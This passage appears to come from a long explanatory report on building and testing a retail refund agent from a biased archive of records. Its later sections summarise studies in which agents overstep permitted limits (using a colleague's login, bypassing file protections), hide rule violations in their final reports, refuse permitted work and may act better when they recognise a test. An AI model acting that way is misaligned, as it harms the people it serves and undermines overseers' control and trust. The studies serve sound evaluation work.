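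The method is also a poor fit for tacit refusals, because it requires a real failure. On its checklist, a rule that someone states fluently without recalling a failure is a sign that the topic is too broad. But there may be no failure to recall from emailing the buyer of a gift, because nobody has ever done it. Kelly's three-way comparison would work better in that case.

### An agent that questions employees

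Interviews take a lot of staff time, so a company may want an AI agent to conduct them. Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues built one that usually starts with junior employees (*Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts*, 2025). It asks a question, updates its notes, criticizes them, and then either asks another question or moves on to another employee, preferably one the first employee has mentioned.

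The researchers ran 864 simulations of companies with 20, 75 or 200 employees, all played by a small language model, GPT-4o mini. The agent had to describe a data table, and knowledge about its columns was scattered among the staff. According to the paper, the agent knew the names of the columns from the start, which made it easier to mention every column, as the final description did in 820 simulations (94.9%). When a model compared the descriptions with the originals, it rated them 4.4 out of 5 for faithfulness but only 2.7 for coherence.

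The more useful finding is that the agent could piece together an answer from people who each knew a part of it, without reaching the one employee in each company who knew everything about the table. In the companies with 200 employees, the agent spoke to that expert in only 14% of simulations. Across all the simulations, reaching the expert had almost no correlation with how faithful the description was.

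Real employees would be harder to interview than the simulated ones, who had no careers to protect and were answering questions about data rather than about rules their colleagues break. The agent could also use the columns as a list of what it still had to find out, but it would have no such list for refusals that nobody wrote down. Zuin and colleagues have begun testing the agent with real employees at Kunumi, the company that funded the work, and report better documentation in preliminary results.

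### A model that infers experts' rules

A company can also have a model work out the rules from what experts do. This could help with corrections that don't include a reason, like a manager's instruction to pay one particular late refund. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, tested the idea on math tutoring. They gave GPT-4o 320 conversations, each ending with a child's mistake, a novice tutor's reply and an expert's reply, and asked it to write down the steps in the experts' thinking. For comparison, they used a three-step framework from an earlier study, based on interviews with four expert tutors.

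They then gave these guides to people with no experience tutoring math, who wrote replies to new mistakes. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and caring.

| Guidance for novices | Participants | Average score compared with experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 0.84 lower |
| Framework from expert interviews | 87 | 0.43 lower |
| Steps inferred from experts' replies | 91 | 0.09 higher |

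The difference between the two kinds of guidance was statistically significant, but it came mostly from caring, and the two groups did not differ significantly in usefulness. The first inferred step was for novices to acknowledge the student's effort, which is easy to do, whereas encouragement was only one of about ten options in the interview framework. That framework was also more of a classification than a set of instructions, so the comparison doesn't prove that experts can't explain their work.

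When GPT-4o itself wrote the replies, the inferred steps again led to higher scores than the interview framework. But general advice from two university teaching websites did about as well overall as the inferred steps, scoring lower on usefulness and higher on caring. Claude 3 Haiku, an older and weaker model, did not improve with the steps it inferred. Eight experienced tutors checked a sample of the scores, and their overall ratings agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's (rank correlation 0.71).

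Researchers had asked the experts how they would have replied to mistakes that novices had already answered, so every conversation included both a novice's reply and an expert's. Most archives provide worse material because they show only what one person did, and mainly in cases that somebody found worth discussing.

The retailer could create similar pairs by asking new and experienced clerks separately how they would handle each of 100 randomly chosen refund requests. If new clerks keep suggesting an action that experienced clerks never choose, it may be a tacit refusal, and an interviewer can ask about it. Nobody appears to have tested this use of the method.

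### A store of reviewed rules

Rules from interviews and documents are useful only if the agent gets the right one at the right moment. In *Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution*, Kirchdorfer, Rebmann and colleagues (2026) propose a shared store with a separate entry for each rule. Each entry states when the rule applies, what to do, why the rule exists and where it came from. A program checks for duplicates and contradictions, and a human expert approves, edits or rejects each change.

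The researchers, from the software company SAP Signavio, tested the idea on an agent that handles employees' purchase requests. They wrote nine documents for an imaginary company, containing 11 purchasing rules in total. They also wrote ten requests that the agent had to either carry out correctly or refuse. Each setup handled every request four times.

| Share of correct outcomes | No company rules | Document search | Rule store |
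|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 30% | 70% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30% | 80% | 95% |

Document search failed to find rules that apply to everything. One policy required every purchase to name a cost center, the department to charge. When an employee asked for notebooks without naming one, the search missed this rule because the policy's wording had little in common with the request. Many prohibitions would have the same problem. No customer's message about a gift resembles a rule against emailing the buyer, so the retailer should attach that rule to every gift return instead of relying on search.

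Most of the rule store's remaining errors were refusals of permitted purchases, caused by an overly broad entry. The retailer could make the same mistake by writing "never email a customer about a return" when it meant only gift buyers, and the agent might then stop sending receipts.

The results are preliminary. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the difference between document search and the rule store was 6 of 40 runs, and those runs covered only ten requests. The design includes human review, but the paper describes the tested rules as automatically extracted, so the experiment doesn't show how much review would help. The study is evidence that agents follow written rules more often when they receive them in this form. Because every rule came from a written document, it doesn't show that a company can fill the store with rules nobody has written down.

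### The cost to candor

Asking people to write down more failures can make them less candid, as Li and Zhao warned. This would also make the existing weights inaccurate. Suppose the retailer starts to attach clerks' names to discussions of exceptions, and the record rate for exceptions falls from 90% to 45%. The archive would then gain only 90 exceptions from the next 10,000 requests. With the old weight of 1.11, these would count as 100, half the true number, and the work would seem to have become more orderly. The retailer would have to repeat its audit after any change in who can read the records. Even then, the embarrassing cases would probably be the first to go unrecorded, and weighting can't recover their details.

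Airlines protect candor by not recording who was flying and by ruling out discipline. Li and Zhao raise similar questions for companies, including who may read the original accounts and whether to keep them separate from performance reviews. They don't recommend anonymity in every case, because a company may also need to hold someone responsible, and staff may want to dispute an account of what they did.

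One compromise is to give the agent only the rule drawn from a case. "Check whether the account is still open" doesn't reveal which clerk lost track of a refund. But the retailer's staff will find it harder to correct a bad rule if nobody can look up the case behind it. Keeping the case but removing names may not protect the clerk, since everyone at a branch with three clerks will know who was working that day.

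### Which remedy suits which omission

Few companies have the resources to do all of this. Weights take little work for a retailer with a complete log, and they can reduce needless escalations. Interviews take more work, so it makes sense to begin with irreversible actions the agent will be able to take, such as sending an email or paying a new account.

| What the archive lacks | Remedy | Main weakness |
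|---|---|---|
| Routine cases in the right proportion | Weights from an audit, or records made from a complete log | The few recorded routine cases may be unusual, and a log omits most steps |
| Ordinary steps within a case | Observing randomly chosen work | It takes time, and people may behave better than usual |
| Reasons for a decision | Critical-incident interviews soon after the event | People forget, or justify themselves |
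| Cases in which a written rule fails | O-I-B-A-R | It is untested and needs a remembered failure |
| Tacit refusals | Comparing possible actions with experienced staff | Someone has to think of the action first |
| Serious matters that staff keep out of writing | Confidential interviews, separate from discipline | Staff may still not trust the promise |
| Records that the owner withholds | Rules without names, written by someone who has read the records | Others can't check the cases behind the rules |
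| Cases that nobody can count | Bounds | The range is often too wide to guide a decision |

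## Testing the agent on routine cases and unrecorded prohibitions

Testing an agent on held-back archived cases reproduces the archive's bias, because those cases passed through the same filters as the rest. Such a test presents the cases as new requests and compares the agent's decisions with the recorded ones. Suppose that at the hypothetical retailer every exception should go to a manager and no routine refund should. An agent that escalates everything would be right on 65% of the 278 archived discussions but only 2% of the real mix of requests. An agent that escalates nothing would be right on 35% of the archived discussions and 98% of the real mix. The test would also contain no tacit refusals.

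Published benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, can have a similar weakness. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their authority, and they acknowledge that the cases may reflect which failures people document and share. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested whether agents meet requirements that users leave unsaid. The best of 16 models met all of them in 48.3% of scenarios. But the researchers had discarded every scenario that all their trial models passed, so the 51.7% failure rate does not show how often the model would fail in ordinary work.

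### Three sets of test cases

The first set consists of routine refunds drawn at random from the till's log for a period after the archive ends. The log doesn't contain what customers said, so clerks have to write realistic requests to go with the entries. The right handling should come from observing what clerks do.

The second set consists of disputed cases from the archive. The retailer has to remove each case and any related emails from the material the agent can search, or the agent could look up the answer. The recorded decision may have depended on something nobody wrote down, so two experienced managers should judge each case afresh.

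The third set covers prohibitions that staff named in interviews but that no record states. Each becomes a task in which the forbidden action is convenient but unnecessary. For example, when a customer brings back a gift without a receipt, the agent could email the buyer, which is forbidden, or search the till's log instead.

The instructions for these tasks must not mention the limit. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents harmless jobs such as tidying a folder. Claude Code went beyond what it was allowed to touch in 0.0% of runs when the prompt spelled out those limits, and in 17.1% when the prompt left them out but the tasks were otherwise identical. Qu, Zhang and colleagues also tested each scenario with scripted cautious, moderate and reckless behavior, and kept only those in which the reckless script broke more limits than the cautious one.

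Each prohibition also needs a similar test case in which the action is permitted, such as emailing a receipt to the customer who asked for it. *Keep It InMind* (2026), a benchmark for agents with memory, has no such cases, so an agent that gave too many warnings could still score well.

### What to count

| Measure | What the retailer counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Needless escalations | Routine cases the agent passes to a manager | All routine test cases |
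| Missed escalations | Cases the agent settles alone although they needed a manager | Disputed cases that needed a manager |
| Prohibited actions taken | Runs in which the agent does what staff said it must not | Runs of the prohibition tasks |
| Permitted actions refused | Runs in which the agent declines the harmless action | Runs of the permitted counterparts |
| Questions asked when the archive is silent | Cases in which the agent asks before acting | Cases that neither the archive nor the instructions settle |

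The retailer wants the first four numbers to be low, but the fifth can be too low or too high. An agent that asked about every refund would rarely break a limit but save nobody any work. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, agents exceeded their authority in 14.0% of runs in which they consulted the user before finishing, and in 21.6% of the others. The difference remained after adjusting for the model, software and type of work, but that doesn't prove that consulting the user caused it. The simulated user answered questions and refused improper proposals but never volunteered the limit. The same design would also suit the retailer's test.

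Averaging the two error rates would be misleading. Suppose the agent handles 9,800 routine refund requests and 200 exceptions. If it needlessly escalates 5% of the routine requests and misses 10% of the exceptions, it makes 490 needless escalations and misses 20 exceptions. Managers may still consider the 20 missed exceptions more serious.

The retailer should take the results from its systems' logs, not from the agent's account of what it did. In *Unfinished-Bench*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) used a program to check whether agents had changed something they were supposed to leave alone. When agents had done so, their final reports often did not disclose it.

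### Comparing the agent with and without the archive

To find out whether the archive causes the errors, the retailer can run the same cases with three versions of the agent: one with no archive, one with the raw archive and one with the corrected archive. The model, instructions and tools stay the same. With 300 routine cases and 300 runs of prohibition tasks, the results might look like this:

| Version | Needless escalations | Prohibited actions taken |
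|---|---|---|
| No archive | 12 (4%) | 45 (15%) |
| Raw archive | 66 (22%) | 48 (16%) |
| Corrected archive | 18 (6%) | 9 (3%) |

In this invented example, the raw archive causes most of the needless escalations, and the correction removes most of them. The raw archive hardly affects prohibited actions, because it contains nothing about them. If the version without an archive had also escalated 22% of routine cases, those escalations would have come from the model or its instructions.

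The 3% in the last row measures only whether the agent follows written rules, because the corrected archive now records the prohibitions from the interviews. To test whether the agent has also become more cautious in general, the retailer can leave half of the prohibitions out of the corrected archive and report the results for each half separately. If the agent still breaks the omitted ones in 15% of runs, it has learned only the particular rules in the archive.

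An agent that searches the archive can switch between versions of it. A fine-tuned agent needs a separately trained copy for each archive, and the original model serves as the version with no archive. The retailer should run each case several times with either kind of agent, since the same agent may decide differently on another attempt.

### Reading the records and acting on them

The comparison can also show no effect because the agent never used the archive. Kozachek and Srivastava (2026), in *Read and Ignore*, observed ten models in four fictional public-service workplaces, such as a hospital planning ward staffing. Each workplace was a folder of records containing problems an agent could find and work on.

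In 1,800 runs, the researchers gave the agents no task. The agents read the records in 96.9% of these runs but produced a file or set themselves a task in only 18.7%. In another 600 runs, the researchers asked for a short summary of the files. The agents produced something in 86.0% of those runs but read the records in only half. When the researchers told agents to look at the files and see what needed doing, the agents read the records in 90% of runs and produced something in 19%.

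A refund agent has a definite task, so the summary runs are a closer comparison than the runs without a task. The retailer should log which records its agent opens and check whether the agent's decisions agree with them. An agent can read the records and still contradict them. In 13.3% of its runs without a task, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote at least one file that contradicted the records.

Most of the models were small or more than a year old, and the files never changed unless the agent changed them. The agents could not ask questions, although in 32.4% of the runs without a task they stated that they needed an instruction. The researchers would have learned more about these runs if the agents could have asked for one.

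The method is easy to reuse. A team copies a folder it already works with, removes sensitive details, marks the decisions an agent could make and records the right answers. Testing on a company's own kind of records matters because how often a model read the files in a nearly empty test folder only weakly predicted how often it read the workplace records (rank correlation 0.19).

### How many trials rare errors need

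Some errors are so serious that even a 1% rate is too high. If an agent fails with probability p, its chance of passing all n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is close to 3 ÷ n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Li and Zhao use it as the limit for unreported failures.

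| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If the retailer handles 2,000 gift returns a year, an agent with a perfect score in 300 trials could still send buyers about 20 emails a year. A shorter test can easily miss the problem, since an agent that fails 1% of the time has a 37% chance of passing all 100 trials. A single failure in 300 raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 1.6%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two versions with failure rates of 1% and 2%, the retailer would need about 2,300 trials of each.

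Repeating the same few tasks doesn't provide independent trials. Suppose the retailer tests ten prohibitions 30 times each and sees no failures. The results are good evidence about those ten, but they amount to only ten observations of the shop's unwritten prohibitions, so the upper bound on the share the agent would break is 26%. Even that bound assumes the ten were chosen at random, and staff probably named the ones that came to mind most easily.

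### Limits agents were not told about

In 2025, language models were very poor at keeping information confidential unless someone told them to. *CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025) gave nine models access to an imaginary company's customer database, then asked for other customers' personal data, internal figures and confidential company knowledge. Eight of the nine each refused at most one of 240 requests. After the researchers added guidelines on confidentiality, refusal rates ranged from 1.7% to 62.9%, but some models became worse at ordinary tasks. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate on two kinds of customer question fell from 38.8% to 33.1%.

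Newer models have had trouble with limits that depend on facts they can't see. In one scenario from *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026), a user asks an agent to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer, but one harmless-looking file is restricted to managers and human resources staff. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, broke the hidden policy in 95.3% of such runs. With general company rules in the prompt, the rate was 40.7%. The prompt also told the models not to ask unnecessary questions, which discouraged the most sensible response, asking the user.

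Lee and colleagues tested agents on a rule they could find, putting it either in the user's instructions or in an internal document that the task pointed to. Across 12 open models, agents broke the rule in 4.7% of runs when the user stated it and 32.2% when it was in the document. Telling the agents to keep going until the task was finished, and prompting them again when they stopped, raised the rates to 8.5% and 43.6%. In almost all of the document-rule violations in these later runs, the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before the agent broke it.

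| Study | What the agents did | Limit not in the instructions | Limit in the instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Failed to refuse a confidential request | 98% to 100%, depending on the model | 37% to 98% |
| Wu and Gong | Broke a policy that depended on hidden facts | 95% | 41%, with general rules only |
| Qu and colleagues | Went beyond the permitted scope (Claude Code) | 17% | 0% |
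| Lee and colleagues | Broke a rule, without being told to keep going | 32%, with the rule in a document | 5% |

In each study, agents respected a limit more often when it was in their instructions, though the rates in different rows aren't comparable. The retailer therefore has a reason to put the most serious prohibitions in the agent's instructions as well as the archive. None of the four studies compares a raw archive with a corrected one. The rules in the last row were also written down, so they aren't tacit refusals.

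Individual results also differ widely from the averages. Without the push to keep going, six of the models tested by Lee and colleagues broke document rules in 50% to 66% of runs, and the other six in 0.5% to 6.2%. Qu and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 exceeded its scope in 1.1% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the agent software. Software that asks before continuing had the lowest rates. The retailer should therefore test the complete agent it plans to use.

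More deliberate reasoning may not do much to stop agents from exceeding their authority. Zhang and colleagues ran four commercial models on 286 tasks with different software and settings, for 6,864 runs. The agents exceeded their authority in 19.3% of runs at low reasoning effort and 19.1% at high effort. In matched tasks, they did so more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when somebody had planted a malicious instruction (17.6%).

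Agents may behave better in real work than these tests suggest. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, took 100 real coding sessions, stopped each partway and had a language model play the user from there. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the worst overreach, the three models they tested averaged between 1.4 and 1.5. When an agent's own login failed and a colleague's was in a nearby file, it used the colleague's in only 1 to 6 of 100 sessions. Overreach was much more common in other scenarios. A written prohibition stopped two of the models from bypassing file protections, but Kimi K3 still bypassed them.

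An AI judge could hardly tell these continued sessions from real ones. This matters because a model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in real use. The retailer could likewise start from a real customer chat and have a model play the customer from there.

### When the agent writes the records

Suppose the agent handles the next 10,000 requests and adds a record of each to the archive. The archive grows from 278 records to 10,278, and the share of exceptions falls from 65% to 3.7%, close to the true 2%. But only 2.7% of the records now show what staff decided. If the agent has been paying for coats without looking them over, thousands of records will make that seem normal. Agents tend to copy stored cases, so later agents can repeat its errors.

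The agent's refusals, like the clerks', will be missing from the records unless it logs them. If it considers emailing the buyer of a gift but searches the till's log instead, an ordinary record will include only the search. An agent can log the rejected option and its reason with almost no effort, while few clerks would have time to. The stated reason may not be the real one, but the retailer could still use the list to see which limits the agent seems to observe.

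Predictive policing is an example of such a loop. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, applied PredPol's published algorithm to police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. Drug arrests were about 200 times as common in two mostly non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere, although estimates from a national health survey suggested that drug use was spread much more evenly. The algorithm would have sent police back to the areas that were already overrepresented. Lum and Isaac then simulated the effect of extra patrols by adding 20% more crime to the data wherever the algorithm sent police. Its predictions became increasingly concentrated in those places.

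Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explain the mechanism with an urn of colored balls. Red balls stand for area A and black ones for area B. Each day someone draws a ball to decide where an officer goes, then puts it back. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of that color goes in. With a red balls, b black balls and a chance of finding a crime of λ_A or λ_B per visit, the next ball added is red with probability

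a × λ_A ÷ (a × λ_A + b × λ_B)

Suppose the chances are 10% in area A and 11% in area B, and the urn holds 50 balls of each color. The next ball added is red with probability 47.6%, slightly below the red share of 50%. As the red share falls, so does this probability, and in the long run the officer goes only to area B. If the two crime rates are equal, the final split depends on the starting balls and on luck, so it does not reflect the equal rates.

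Crimes reported by residents weaken the effect in this model but don't remove it. Inverse-probability weighting, based on how often police visit each area, corrects it. In simulations of two areas with the Oakland data, the uncorrected urn sent all patrols to the area that should have received 56.7% of them, while the corrected urn settled near that share.

These results come from simulations and depend on their assumptions. Ensign and colleagues assume that officers find crimes at the true rate wherever they go, and warn that the correction may fail if they don't. Lum and Isaac estimated drug crime from where users live, and PredPol did not predict drug crime. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replies that the loop doesn't depend on that estimate, because even representative data would become unrepresentative if police found extra crime wherever the algorithm sent them.

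A field experiment in Los Angeles did not find the racial bias that critics feared. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, by Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, compared days when police followed the algorithm's maps with randomly chosen days when they followed a human analyst's. The shares of arrests by racial and ethnic group did not differ significantly between the two. The algorithm used crimes such as burglary, which are mostly reported by the public, and the urn model also suggests that such crimes are less prone to the loop. The comparison can't rule out a bias that the analysts shared, and two of the three authors co-founded PredPol.

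The retailer could create the same kind of loop by letting its agent choose which returned parcels to open. If 10% of coats and 11% of shoes come back damaged, and the agent opens parcels in proportion to the damage already on record, it may end up opening only parcels of shoes. The archive would then gain no new records of damaged coats. To prevent this, the agent can open a fixed share of parcels at random and log how likely it was to open each one, so that the retailer can weight the results.

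The retailer should also label every record the agent writes and let later versions learn only from those staff have checked. The retailer can repeat the three-way comparison with fresh routine cases whenever the archive changes substantially. Logs from the tests have to stay out of the archive, or the next version of the agent may find the answers there.
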